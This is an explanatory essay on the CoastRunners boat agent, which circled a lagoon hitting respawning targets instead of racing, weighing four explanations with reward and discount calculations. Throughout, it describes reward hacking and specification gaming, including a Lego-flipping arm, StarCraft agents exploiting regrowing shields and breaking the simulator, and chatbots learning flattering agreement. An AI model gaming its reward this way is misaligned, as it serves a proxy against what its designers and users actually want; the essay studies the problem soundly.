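# The CoastRunners boat-looping agent under stronger reinforcement learning

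## The game, the score and what OpenAI reported

CoastRunners is a browser game about motorboat racing. In December 2016 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company that was then a nonprofit about a year old, described a program that had learned to play it. Instead of racing, the program steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets. Targets reappear some time after a boat hits them, and the program timed its circle to arrive just as they came back. It outscored human players without having to finish the race, even though its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

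Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described the case in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short company blog post published on December 21, 2016. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark that measured how well its learning programs handled racing games. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing quickly, and preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had reasonably assumed that a high score would go with a good race, since a boat that drives the course passes targets as it goes. The assumption failed because the agent could keep scoring by looping through a lagoon and hitting the targets there.

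OpenAI reported that the loop scored higher than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way, and that the program averaged 20 percent above human players. The second comparison depends on who the players were, but the post doesn't give raw scores, the number of players, or whether they were playing for points or to finish. Someone who treats the game as a race is easy to beat on points, so the 20 percent is weak evidence of superhuman skill. It also doesn't show how much a person would score by deliberately looping in the lagoon.

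### Reinforcement learning, explained with the boat

OpenAI trained the program, called the agent, by reinforcement learning, which *Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves* (Metz, 2017) described as a way for machines to learn tasks "through extreme trial and error". The agent repeatedly observes the game and chooses an action (here, which keys to press). After each action it receives a number, the reward, which in CoastRunners came from the game score. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, but nobody tells the agent how to get that reward.

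The total is the return: the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to end. Researchers often count later rewards for less. They pick a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, and shrink a reward's weight by that factor with every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here G is the return, r₁ the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. γ sets how much later rewards count. OpenAI (2016) published a starter agent for outside researchers with γ at 0.99, and by default it acted five times a second in browser games. A reward 14 seconds away therefore counts half as much as an immediate one, a reward a minute away about 5 percent as much, and a reward three minutes away about a hundredth of 1 percent. A prize at the end of a long race would count for almost nothing. These settings were typical of the time, but no source links them to the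 CoastRunners agent.

The same code learns a policy by trial and error. A neural network takes the screen as input and outputs a probability for each available action, along with a forecast of the return still to come. The agent plays for about 20 steps, or roughly four seconds of game time, then adds the discounted rewards it received to its forecast of the remaining return. The update makes the actions just taken more likely if this total is higher than the earlier forecast, and less likely if it is lower. Several copies of the agent play at once and send their updates to one shared network. The method is called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), and nothing in it is specific to boats, laps or finish lines.

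An agent can only strengthen behavior it has tried, so it also needs exploration, which means trying actions other than those that now look best in order to discover better ones. OpenAI's starter agent explores a little because it gets a small bonus in training for keeping its choices varied. Small variations may not be enough. If a boat that already circles the lagoon well drifts out for a second, it misses a target, and the change looks like a mistake. Perhaps a fast run around the whole course would earn more, but the agent would have to abandon the circle for a long stretch to find out. A policy is a local optimum if no small change improves it but a very different policy would earn more. A reward-maximizing policy has the highest possible expected return under the reward as written, and there may be several such policies. A boat circling the lagoon could be following either kind of policy,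 and the two can look exactly alike from the outside.

The game score was the proxy reward, the one the agent trained on. The true reward measures what the designers wanted, in this case something like racing well. Earning a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, or specification gaming.

### OpenAI's Universe platform

The agent played through Universe, software that OpenAI had released sixteen days before the post. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explained that the platform let a program use a computer the way a person does. The program received the pixels of the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements over a remote desktop connection, without access to the game's internals. The first release included 1,000 games in Flash, then a common format for web games, and 100 of them came with a reward. Each Flash game stores its score differently,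 so to get the reward OpenAI built a neural network that read the score off the screen.

The launch announcement reported that reinforcement learning had worked on several Flash racing games, which it did not name, after standard adjustments such as rescaling the rewards. It credited Amodei and others with the first agent results. Amodei later told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had been excited about Universe as a test bed for safety because, with a hundred racing games, researchers could train an agent on one and watch how it misbehaved on another.

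In *Retro Contest* (2018), which introduced a successor to Universe called Gym Retro, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been able to get good results from Universe. The games ran asynchronously, meaning they did not wait for the agent, and they could run only in real time. They were also often unreliable because Universe detected the state of a game from the screen.

Training is slow because the games run in real time. On Neon Race, another browser racing game, OpenAI's starter agent needed one to two hours to reach 80 percent of the maximal score with 16 copies playing at once, and about 12 hours to reach all of it. That comes to 192 hours of play, or some 3.5 million actions, most of them spent on the last fifth of the score. The agent also reacted with a delay. Over the public internet, OpenAI measured an average of about 150 milliseconds between an event on the screen and the agent's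 response, falling to 40 when agent and game shared a machine. Hitting three targets in the lagoon just as they reappear, despite these limits, takes good control of the boat, so the agent was not steering at random.

Human baselines in Universe also depend on the conditions people played under. The comparison is fair in that people used the same screen and keyboard as the agent, but Universe ran the table-tennis game Pong at four times normal speed. At that speed, people scored only −11 on a scale from −21 to 21, while the agent scored +17. The conditions for the human CoastRunners players are missing, so the agent's margin over them is hard to interpret.

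### Gaps in the record

OpenAI's post, a short warning about reward design, also omits most of what a reader would need to judge the agent as a learner. Clark and Amodei do not name the algorithm. They give no discount factor or training time, so the loop could have been the settled result of long training or a phase that more training would have ended. They also don't give the number of runs, so every agent that OpenAI trained on the game may have ended up in the lagoon, or this may have been the most striking of several.

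The post also does not give the length of an episode. A boat that loops never finishes the race, so something else has to end the episode. In the code of OpenAI's starter agent, an episode ends when the game ends or when the agent reaches a step limit. A looping boat's score grows roughly in proportion to time, so a higher limit would raise it without changing the score of a completed race. The 20 percent margin therefore depends on when the episode was cut off.

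Clark and Amodei mention no bonus for crossing the finish line or for coming first, but they do not rule one out. Seven months later, Amodei told Wiblin that passing targets was the only way to get points, and that OpenAI could not change this because the game came programmed that way. He added that the race runs for a few laps and that the targets also give the boat turbo, which makes it faster and faster. He called the loop "the correct solution", a claim about the reward-maximizing policy that needs its own argument. These were loose spoken remarks in a long interview, but they come from one of the two people who reported the case. Taken at face value, they mean that finishing earned nothing in itself.

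Second-hand descriptions of the rules are less helpful because they conflict. A Manhattan Institute article says that a player can win without crossing the finish line. A listing for JoriGames' browser game *Coast Runners* gives the goal as reaching the finish line first and advertises nine circuits, though it may describe a different version. Either way, the agent received the score, so being declared the winner would have affected its training only if winning earned points.

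Later retellings have spread the story but added little detail. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) discusses the faulty reward among its opening cases. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 65, *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*, and cites only OpenAI's post. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, quotes the post at length but adds no details of the training. The database entry, the collection and Amodei's interview all omit the algorithm, the discount factor, the training time, the number of runs and the length of an episode.

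Dharna and colleagues also repeat a common error by calling CoastRunners an Atari game and placing it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard research collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. CoastRunners was a browser game, but Universe included both Atari and Flash games, which may explain the confusion. The error makes the experiment look simpler than it was, because researchers can read an Atari game's score directly from the program's memory but could not do this with Universe's browser games.

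The looping is well documented, but almost nothing is known about the training that produced it. This is a problem because people cite the boat as evidence about what better learning would do. Here, a stronger learner means a training method that reaches a higher return on the same reward, whether through better exploration, longer foresight, a larger network or more training. Understanding what the designers meant is a separate ability, and a program could have either one without the other. Was looping the best policy for the reward the agent was given? Would a stronger learner have started looping sooner, or eventually stopped? What reward, if any, would have prevented the looping, and would it have worked better than learning the goal from people, as Clark and Amodei proposed?

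## Four readings of the looping boat

The gaps in the record allow four explanations of the loop, which lead to different forecasts for a stronger learner. The score may have favored circling, in which case a stronger learner would circle more effectively. The agent may have picked up circling as a habit early on and never lost it. Perhaps it circled because it had no concept of a race. Or the loop may have resulted from a mistake in one game's layout, in which case it is little evidence about learning in general.

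### A score that favored the loop

In their OpenAI post, Clark and Amodei blamed a misspecified reward. They treated the boat as one case of a common problem, which is that designers often can't write down exactly what they want and so use a proxy. The proxy often works, but when it fails, the system can be unreliable or unpredictable. On this account, the learning itself worked, and the agent became good at scoring points.

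Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, writing for the AI company DeepMind in *Specification gaming* (2020), had collected about 60 cases of programs that satisfied the literal objective without achieving its purpose. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which is much easier than stacking it. They attributed such behavior to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm" (RL is reinforcement learning). They added that someone who builds learning algorithms could take it as a good sign, since the agent found a new way to reach the objective it was given.

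They therefore forecast that even when a reward is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, which may leave the poorer one closer to what the designers intended. In CoastRunners, a clumsier agent that could never time the circle might have kept driving the course, picking up targets, and looked better behaved.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and they say it changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. That description assumes there was also a reward for finishing. If Amodei was right that targets were the only source of points, the targets were the entire reward. Krakovna and colleagues also state that circling was optimal without calculating it. OpenAI compared the loop only with completing the course in the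 normal way, not with other loops or unusual routes.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation of why more training wouldn't cure the problem. It presents tiny test worlds, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance measure that captures what the designers want. In some worlds the two are identical, and the difficulty lies elsewhere. One of these has a gold coin worth 50 points and a flask of whisky worth 5, but an agent that drinks the whisky then moves at random most of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. An agent that leaves the flask alone earns more, so training on the reward favors the behavior the designers want. In other worlds the reward and the hidden measure differ, and the agent has no incentive to correct the faulty reward because correcting it earns nothing.

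One of those worlds is a small copy of CoastRunners. A boat on a square track scores 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It scores the same whether it drives laps or rocks back and forth over a single tile. The copy is therefore a milder case than the original, where looping scored more than finishing normally. The argument covers both cases, since neither reward gives the agent a reason to prefer laps.

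Clark still held this view nine years later, by then at the AI company Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) recalled Amodei saying of the boat, "I love this boat" and "It explains the safety problem". Clark then said there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a confusing reward that correlates with being helpful in a conversation. Earlier in the speech, Clark described a friend who has manic episodes and announces plans to leave for Antarctica. Clark tells the friend to sleep on it, whereas a chatbot might reply that the friend is absolutely right. If agreeable answers earn reward, a chatbot can learn to agree with users in the same way the boat learned to hit targets.

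The speech makes an analogy without measurements to support it, and it is an unreliable source on the details of the boat. Clark remembers a single high-score barrel in the center of the course and a boat that bounces off walls to get back to it. The 2016 post describes the scene differently and is the better record because Clark and Amodei wrote it at the time.

If the loop was the highest-scoring route, a stronger learner should find it sooner, time it more exactly and keep to it as long as the scoring stays the same. It would leave the lagoon only for a higher-scoring route, which could be another loop somewhere else.

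### A habit that training fell into

Clark calls the high score the boat's goal and describes the boat as willing to set itself on fire to get it. Under the habit explanation, training the boat on the score doesn't make the score its goal. During training, reward strengthens whatever the network was computing just before the points came in, but the trained network need not represent the score at all. A network that recognizes the lagoon and steers left would drive the same circle as one that works out which route scores the most points. Both would earn the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for telling them apart.

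The habit could have formed in a few steps. Early in training, an agent acts almost at random. At some point the boat strays into the lagoon, turns, and hits a target, and the training update makes turning there a little more likely. The next time the boat enters the lagoon, it turns again. Turning keeps it in the lagoon, where it keeps circling, and the points from each circle strengthen the response. An agent of this type learns only from its own play, so because the boat rarely leaves the lagoon, the agent gets almost no experience of doing anything else.

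A thought experiment with chess takes the idea to an extreme. A program has learned to guard its king, and its trainers switch to a reward that it can earn only by moving the king out in front of the enemy pawns. The policy that maximizes this reward is obvious, but the program avoids every position that leads there, so it never earns the reward and learns nothing from it. Anyone who predicted its behavior from the new reward alone would be wrong, however long the training ran.

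Natural selection is a looser parallel. It favored animals that left many descendants, yet people mostly pursue food, company and status, and few try to have as many descendants as possible. So selecting for a result does not always produce a creature that aims at it. This is weak evidence about the boat, because human brains probably aren't pure reinforcement learners, and many people do care a good deal about having healthy grandchildren.

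A more serious objection is that methods like the one in OpenAI's starter agent adjust the policy in the direction that seems to raise reward, so if one policy earns more than another, there is good reason to expect training to favor it. This isn't guaranteed, because the agent first has to try something close to the policy that earns more. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how widely the agent explores, and an agent capable enough to worry anyone would probably need to explore widely to become that capable.

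The habit explanation is harder to defend if the agent can plan. Suppose an agent has always earned one point for raspberries, and a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent learns only from what it has already tried and never enters the maze, the blueberry has no effect on it. But if it can model the world well enough to predict what is in the maze and the reward for it, it should go and get the blueberry. Defenders of the habit explanation reply that planners also rely on learned estimates of how good each situation is, which can be badly wrong for situations they have never encountered. Their opponents answer that a planner that predicts a large reward will normally correct its estimate. The two sides disagree about how often real planners get stuck, which is an empirical question.

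One objection to the habit explanation is that training would remove a useless habit. Suppose the game rewarded winning the race, and the boat had picked up a habit of driving one circle on the way. Runs with smaller circles would finish sooner and win more often, so training would shrink the circle until it disappeared. Defenders of the habit explanation accept this for training without end, but answer that real training always stops somewhere, and that a learned response stays in the network until something overwrites it. The objection is weaker for the game OpenAI used, because the circle itself earned points and nothing in training pushed the boat to shrink it.

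The boat's precise timing is evidence against a pure accident. Chance could have started the boat circling, but something else then refined the circle, and the score is the obvious candidate.

If the habit explanation is right, the effect of a stronger learner depends on what makes it stronger. More training with the same limited exploration would strengthen the habit. Wider exploration would make early accidents matter less, and the boat would settle on whatever behavior earns the most reward, which may or may not be racing. Separate runs should also differ, with some boats circling in the lagoon and others doing something else. The number of runs therefore matters, and OpenAI did not report it.

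### How both can be true of the same run

The faulty score explains which policy earns the most points, while habit explains how a particular agent came to its policy. A boat could stumble into the lagoon in its first hour, keep circling because circling had earned points before, never reach the finish line again, and still be following the highest-scoring policy in the game. Habit would have kept it from trying anything else, but trying would not have helped because no other policy scores higher.

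OpenAI's comparison makes this combination plausible because, whatever kept the boat in the lagoon, it scored more there than it would have in a normal race. But there might be a still better route that the agent never found, in which case the loop was a local optimum and the habit was lowering its score. The agent may also have explored the course thoroughly and settled on the loop because no other route scored nearly as well.

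Changing the score would help separate these three cases. A researcher could raise the reward for finishing until a completed race clearly outscores the loop, then continue training the same agent. An agent that explores enough to discover the higher reward will switch to racing, while one that loops out of habit will keep circling because it never reaches the finish line. A second agent, trained from scratch on the new score, would serve as a control. If it learns to race and the first agent doesn't, the first agent's earlier training is the cause. OpenAI reported no such test.

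### An agent that did not know what a race is

People can tell from the boats, course and finish line that CoastRunners is a race before they score a point, but the agent had only pixels and the score. Dharna and colleagues see the main difference as that a human player can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind, with winning above hitting targets, while an algorithm only optimizes its score.

Dharna and colleagues describe something similar in NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must bring an amulet from the bottom of a maze to the surface. Agents in a 2021 competition earned points for intermediate feats such as killing monsters. Many of the high scorers stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress toward the amulet. Dharna and colleagues comment that the agents did not know this was undesirable.

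Leike and colleagues concede that it may seem unfair to judge an agent by a measure it never sees. In their own small boat environment, nothing tells the agent that rocking back and forth over one tile is a less valid way to earn points than driving around the track. They use such a measure anyway because rewards in practice are likely to contain mistakes, and they want agents that infer and follow what the designers meant.

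OpenAI's post criticizes the reward but also contains a version of this idea. Clark and Amodei suggested training an agent on many similar games so it could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. Since racing games typically reward finishing, the inferred reward might put finishing first and give less weight to the oddities of CoastRunners' score. They thought this was closer to how a person plays. They also noted that an agent trained on games where leaving the road carries little penalty might conclude that it is harmless in a setting where it isn't.

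In 2016 no program had much common sense, but language models have changed that. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* points out that a person can now outline a program in ordinary language and have a system like Claude write it, with an ability to "do what you mean" that older software lacked. The paper uses this to argue against a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI software engineer maximizes a criterion its user wrote down, with terrible results. If the same ability carries over to games, a model asked to play a boat race would presumably try to race the boat.

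The word "asks" matters here because a request is different from a training reward. If an agent knows exactly what a race is but its trainers keep rewarding only the score, every update still strengthens whatever scored, regardless of what the agent knows about racing. Understanding the game well might even help it find the lagoon sooner. For understanding to keep the boat on the course, something has to make the agent act on it, such as earlier training in following people's intentions that survives the new reward. Clark and Amodei's proposal avoids this problem by replacing the score with the inferred reward. That could well work, but because it changes the reward, its success wouldn't show that understanding is enough.

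If this explanation is right, a learner with better exploration or a larger network would still loop unless it also had the concept of a race. An agent with that concept would finish the course even if it could see the lagoon and could still score by hitting the targets.

### One badly placed lagoon

A more deflating reading is that the looping was unsurprising, because the game gave points for hitting targets that reappeared. The lesson would then be to read a game's rules before using its score as a reward.

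Dharna and colleagues ask whether the agent would have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon, and they answer "likely not". If items along a path reappear, an agent rewarded for collecting them can keep scoring in one place instead of following the path. The reward looks sensible on its own, so designers have to study it together with the environment to see the problem. The answer about the lagoon is a judgment, since they did not test a different layout, but it is hard to dispute for targets that never return, because a boat that has used up the targets in one place has to go elsewhere for more.

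If this reading fully explains the looping, the problem is easy to fix and the case offers little evidence about capability. Once someone stops the targets from reappearing or moves them apart, a stronger learner will race faster.

A result from another game makes that less certain. Dharna and colleagues also report on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units and their shields, but one type of enemy has shields that grow back. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again, much as the boat kept hitting the targets that reappeared in the lagoon. The designers patched the exploit, and the agents then found a way to break the simulator. One case doesn't establish that every repair fails, but this reward looked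 sound after the first repair and was clearly still flawed.

Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to expect more of this as tasks become more complicated. Designers make assumptions without noticing, and a complicated task has room for more of them. A person can list the places where a boat might circle in a small game, but nobody could write the equivalent list for an agent that manages city traffic, one of their examples.

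Repairs also have a theoretical limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), which cites the boat as an example, calls a pair of proxy and true rewards unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The paper proves that when the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant, meaning that it does not distinguish between policies. Pairs that rank all policies in the same order are a trivial exception. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

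So a repaired CoastRunners score that still differs from what the designers want will rank some pair of policies differently than the designers would. This result is limited, because both policies could be poor ones that no trained agent would settle on, and the best policy under the repaired score could still race very well. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, but a designer who only wants a boat that finishes needs a much weaker guarantee.

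### Where the explanations part

The four explanations disagree on four points, and each point needs a different kind of evidence. Whether the score favored looping can be calculated from the rules, the layout and the length of an episode. To find out what better learners do, researchers have to train several on the same faulty reward and compare them. To test whether understanding helps, they need an agent that can say what a race is but is still rewarded with points. They have to test any repair on a learner strong enough to find a remaining exploit, since a weak one may race only because it missed the exploit.

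| Explanation | What the score favored | Stronger learner, same score | Learner that understands racing | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty score | Looping | Loops sooner and more precisely | Loops while looping pays | Races, unless another exploit pays more |
| Habit | Looping or something the agent never tried | More training entrenches the loop; wider exploration can end it | Benefits only if understanding leads it to try the course | A new agent may race; one that already circles may not |
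| No idea of a race | Looping | Loops as before | Races | Races, though understanding would have been enough |
| Badly placed lagoon | Looping, in this layout | Loops here, races on most other courses | Differs little from other learners | Races |

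## Was looping the policy that earned the most reward?

Accounts of CoastRunners often overstate the evidence. Amodei called the loop the correct solution, Krakovna and colleagues called circling the optimal policy, and Dharna and colleagues described a policy that "maximizes the reward". OpenAI reported only that the loop scored more than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way.

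Looping scored more than normal racing, but that doesn't prove it scored more than every other policy. The agent might have scored more by circling for a while and then finishing, or by following a longer loop past more targets. A stronger learner would stay in the lagoon only if no other policy scored more. If another loop scored more, the learner would move to a different part of the course and still never finish. If circling and then finishing scored more, it would finish the race late.

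The boat hit the three targets in the lagoon just as they reappeared, which suggests that it earned nearly as much as it could from those three. But a circuit past five or six targets might have earned more in the same time. The boat also kept catching fire and ramming other boats, and if those accidents slowed it down, a boat that avoided them could have hit more targets. The 20 percent margin over human players doesn't show that looping earned the most reward, because an average player's score is not the highest possible score. On many Atari games, the best human scores are far above those of the testers whom researchers use as the human baseline.

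### One behavior, two causes

Watching an agent is not enough to tell whether its policy is the best one. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares. The agent loses a tenth of a point for each step and gains 10 points for reaching the goal in the far corner. Falling into either of two pits ends the episode and normally loses the agent 10 points, but students can change that penalty.

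In a small grid where falling into a pit earned 5 points, the agent learned to dive into the pit in all ten training runs, although the best policy, calculated exactly, was to walk to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, the goal is worth 6.38 points from the starting square and the pit only about 4. The agent chose the pit because it was closer, and falling in ended the episode before the agent could find the goal. When the pit's reward is 20 points, the agent behaves the same way, but diving in is now the best policy because the pit is worth 16.86 points from the start. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Jueng admits to having first misread the 5-point case as reward hacking.

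In OpenAI's comparison, the boat's loop scored more than the normal race its designers wanted, unlike the 5-point pit, which was worth less than the goal. A third policy that nobody tried may still earn more than the loop. To rule that out, someone would have to work out the best policy from the rules of CoastRunners and compare the agent with it, as Jueng did for the grid. Nobody has published such a calculation.

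### Did a shaping reward change the best policy?

Krakovna and colleagues' explanation, that a shaping reward "changed the optimal policy", holds only if an earlier reward had a different optimal policy.

Extra rewards can make looping the policy that earns the most. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a small example. A bicycle moves along a line of positions toward a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point per move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. Moving forward and then back used to lose 2 points, but now it earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can earn any amount by going back and forth, so the 100 points at the goal no longer matter. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal and did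 not penalize it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

The slides explain a theorem from a 1999 paper of the same name. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form is potential-based shaping. The designer attaches a number Φ to every state and pays the discounted change in it:

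F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In Klassen's example, Φ rises by 3 with each position, so a move forward earns 3 extra points and a move back loses them. Without discounting, the extra reward around any closed circuit adds up to zero, so the circuit's total reward doesn't change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

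CoastRunners doesn't fit this account well, because OpenAI's post mentions no bonus on top of the game's own score. If targets were the only source of points, as Amodei recalled, every policy would earn zero without them, so circling would tie with racing.

If the score did include points for finishing, the statement could be true. The target points are not potential-based, since the boat earns them again on every circle of the lagoon. A reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy, but it doesn't always. Whether it does here depends on how many points the targets and finishing are worth, and how much the agent's training discounts later rewards.

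### A lagoon with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, not measured from CoastRunners. Suppose the course takes 100 seconds and gives 200 points, spread evenly along the way, and finishing ends the episode. The lagoon is 10 seconds from the start, and each circle there takes 10 seconds and gives 30 points, also spread evenly. A racing boat therefore earns 2 points a second until it finishes, and a circling boat earns 3 points a second for as long as the episode lasts.

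If the episode lasts T seconds, the looping boat earns 20 points on the way to the lagoon and 3 points for each second after that:

looping = 20 + 3(T − 10) = 3T − 10

A racing boat earns 2 points per second until it finishes, and never more than 200 in total, however long the time limit is. The looping boat pulls ahead of the racing boat as soon as it starts to circle, and after 70 seconds it has the 200 points that a completed race earns. It leads 290 to 200 at 100 seconds and 590 to 200 at 200 seconds.

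In this model, looping earns 20 percent more reward than completing the race if the episode lasts about 83 seconds, 45 percent more at 100 seconds and 195 percent more at 200. OpenAI's 20 percent figure compares the boat with human players rather than with a completed race, so we can't infer the episode length from it. Still, such a small margin would be surprising if the boat had circled for several times the length of a race in a lagoon as rich in reward as the model assumes. Perhaps the episodes were short, the human players scored well, or the lagoon yielded little more reward per second than the course.

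Looping can earn more in total even if it earns fewer points per second. If a circle earns only 15 points, circling earns 1.5 points a second and racing earns 2. But racing stops after 100 seconds, and a boat that keeps circling catches up at 130 seconds. A boat can therefore gain from looping either because the loop earns points faster or because it never ends. OpenAI's post doesn't say which applied to CoastRunners. The difference matters a lot for learning, because the advantage of an endless loop appears only if the learner counts rewards far enough into the future.

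### What longer foresight does

Now take away the time limit and apply a discount factor γ to each second. The race is then worth

2(1 − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ)

and looping, counted from the start of the race, is worth

[2(1 − γ¹⁰) + 3γ¹⁰] / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the race is worth about 127 points and looping about 290. Discounting by 0.99 has the same effect on the expected score as a 1 percent chance every second that the game ends. The race loses value because the game might end before the boat reaches the later part of the course, and the expected score from looping is no longer infinite.

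In the 30-point lagoon, looping beats racing at every discount factor γ above zero. The boat reaches the lagoon after 10 seconds either way, and from there looping earns 3 points a second while racing earns 2, so looping stays ahead. In the 15-point lagoon, a boat that has reached the lagoon does better to race on if γ is below about 0.985 and to loop if it is above. Improving the foresight of a short-sighted agent would therefore make it loop instead of finishing the race.

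A reward for finishing could reverse the comparison in the 30-point lagoon. Suppose that crossing the line pays a bonus of B points. A boat at the lagoon is 90 seconds from the finish, so the bonus counts for γ⁹⁰B. Staying is worth 3/(1 − γ). Leaving is worth 2(1 − γ⁹⁰)/(1 − γ) for the rest of the course, plus the discounted bonus. Racing wins if

B > (1/γ⁹⁰ + 2) / (1 − γ).

The values in the middle columns are in points, counted from the start and without any bonus.

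| Discount factor per second | Racing | Looping | Bonus needed for racing to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 23 | about 131,000 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 52 | about 2,060 |
| 0.99 | 127 | 290 | about 447 |
| 0.999 | 190 | 2,990 | about 3,090 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 200 | no limit | no finite bonus is enough |

At γ = 0.9, a reward 90 seconds away counts for almost nothing, so the finish bonus has to be enormous to make finishing better than looping. At 0.99, any bonus above 447 points is enough. The settings of OpenAI's starter agent are equivalent to a γ of about 0.951 per second, which would require a bonus of about 1,900 points, more than nine times the reward available from the whole course. If the CoastRunners agent had similar settings, it could have kept looping despite a generous finish bonus.

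But the required bonus rises again as γ approaches 1, because the agent gives more weight to the many circles it could still drive, and their small rewards add up to more than a single bonus. With a bonus of 1,000 points, the best policy is to loop at γ = 0.95, to race at 0.99, and to loop again at 0.999. Krakovna and colleagues' statement would then be true at 0.95 and 0.999, where the best policy with the bonus alone is to finish as soon as possible, and adding the target points changes it to looping. At 0.99, adding the target points doesn't change the best policy.

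In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found in an experiment that foresight can be harmful, which they call the positive circuits problem. If an agent can repeat a route that gains more reward than it loses, and later rewards count in full, repeating the route is worth more than reaching any goal that ends the episode. Their agents drove a simulated car that had to get to the top of a hill. The rewards came from models of how 19 people had rewarded earlier agents on the same task. Knox and Stone trained agents on each model at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, and ended an episode after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

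With no discounting, the final agents for all 19 models did as badly as the task allowed, and at a discount factor of 0.99 this was true of 18. Knox and Stone watched five of the undiscounted agents, and all five drove in circuits. These agents had learned to collect more reward than agents trained only on immediate reward, but they reached the hilltop less often. Many had done well early in training and then got worse. One weakness is that the 19 people had been training agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different rewards to an agent that planned ahead. The experiment also used human feedback instead of a game score. It shows that longer foresight can produce looping in a trained agent, but the discount factor at which this happened can't be applied to the boat.

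Longer foresight therefore stops the looping only if finishing earns enough reward to make up for what the boat loses by no longer circling. If finishing earns little or nothing, looping earns more, and an agent with better foresight has even more reason to loop. Amodei recalled that only targets earned points, which would make this the case in CoastRunners.

### Circling first and finishing later

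A time limit changes the picture, because an agent that can tell how much time is left has another option. It can circle until 90 seconds remain and then drive to the finish. In the model with the 30-point lagoon and no discounting, that earns 20 points before the lagoon, 3 points for each second of circling, 180 points on the rest of the course, and the bonus:

looping, then finishing = 20 + 3(T − 100) + 180 + B = 3T − 100 + B

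Looping before finishing earns more than looping until time runs out if the bonus is more than 90 points. It earns more than driving straight to the finish whenever the time limit is longer than 100 seconds, whatever the bonus, because the boat collects it either way. With a limit of 200 seconds and a bonus of 100 points, driving straight to the finish earns 300 points, looping until time runs out earns 590, and looping before finishing earns 600.

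Here a loop can score almost twice as much as a normal race and still not be optimal. An agent that learned the loop would match OpenAI's description exactly, but a stronger learner trained on the same reward would complete the course. The stronger learner would still behave badly, because it would spend half the race in the lagoon and cross the line at the last moment. A test that checked only whether the boat finished would not detect this.

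Without a time limit, and with a constant discount factor, the mixed policy never beats both of the others. After each circle the boat is back where it was and faces the same choice, so if leaving is better, it should leave at once. An agent can therefore gain from delaying its finish only if it has a way to tell the time, such as a clock on the screen. OpenAI's post doesn't mention one.

Looping may also tie with another policy for the most reward. For the gridworld copy of the boat race, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives a penalty of 1 point per step. With that penalty, looping by moving back and forth over one tile earns half a point per step, the same as driving laps, so both policies are optimal there.

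### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Making finishing worth far more than any target may not be enough to get the boat to finish. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows why. It distinguishes what people want for its own sake from what they want because it leads there. Hitting a target is useful in a race if it keeps the boat on course, but the designers don't want it for itself. The paper proves that in some environments, an agent that earns a little reward for useful steps will behave very differently from a person, who would take those steps and go on to the goal.

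Their example has three states. The agent usually sits in a common state that pays nothing. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the intermediate state, which costs 1 point. From there it can stay, or move to the goal, which pays a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the common state and has to wait again. The designers want the highest average reward per step, and the best the agent can do is to keep going around:

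best average reward = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

For example, if M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 999 points, or about 9.8 per step.

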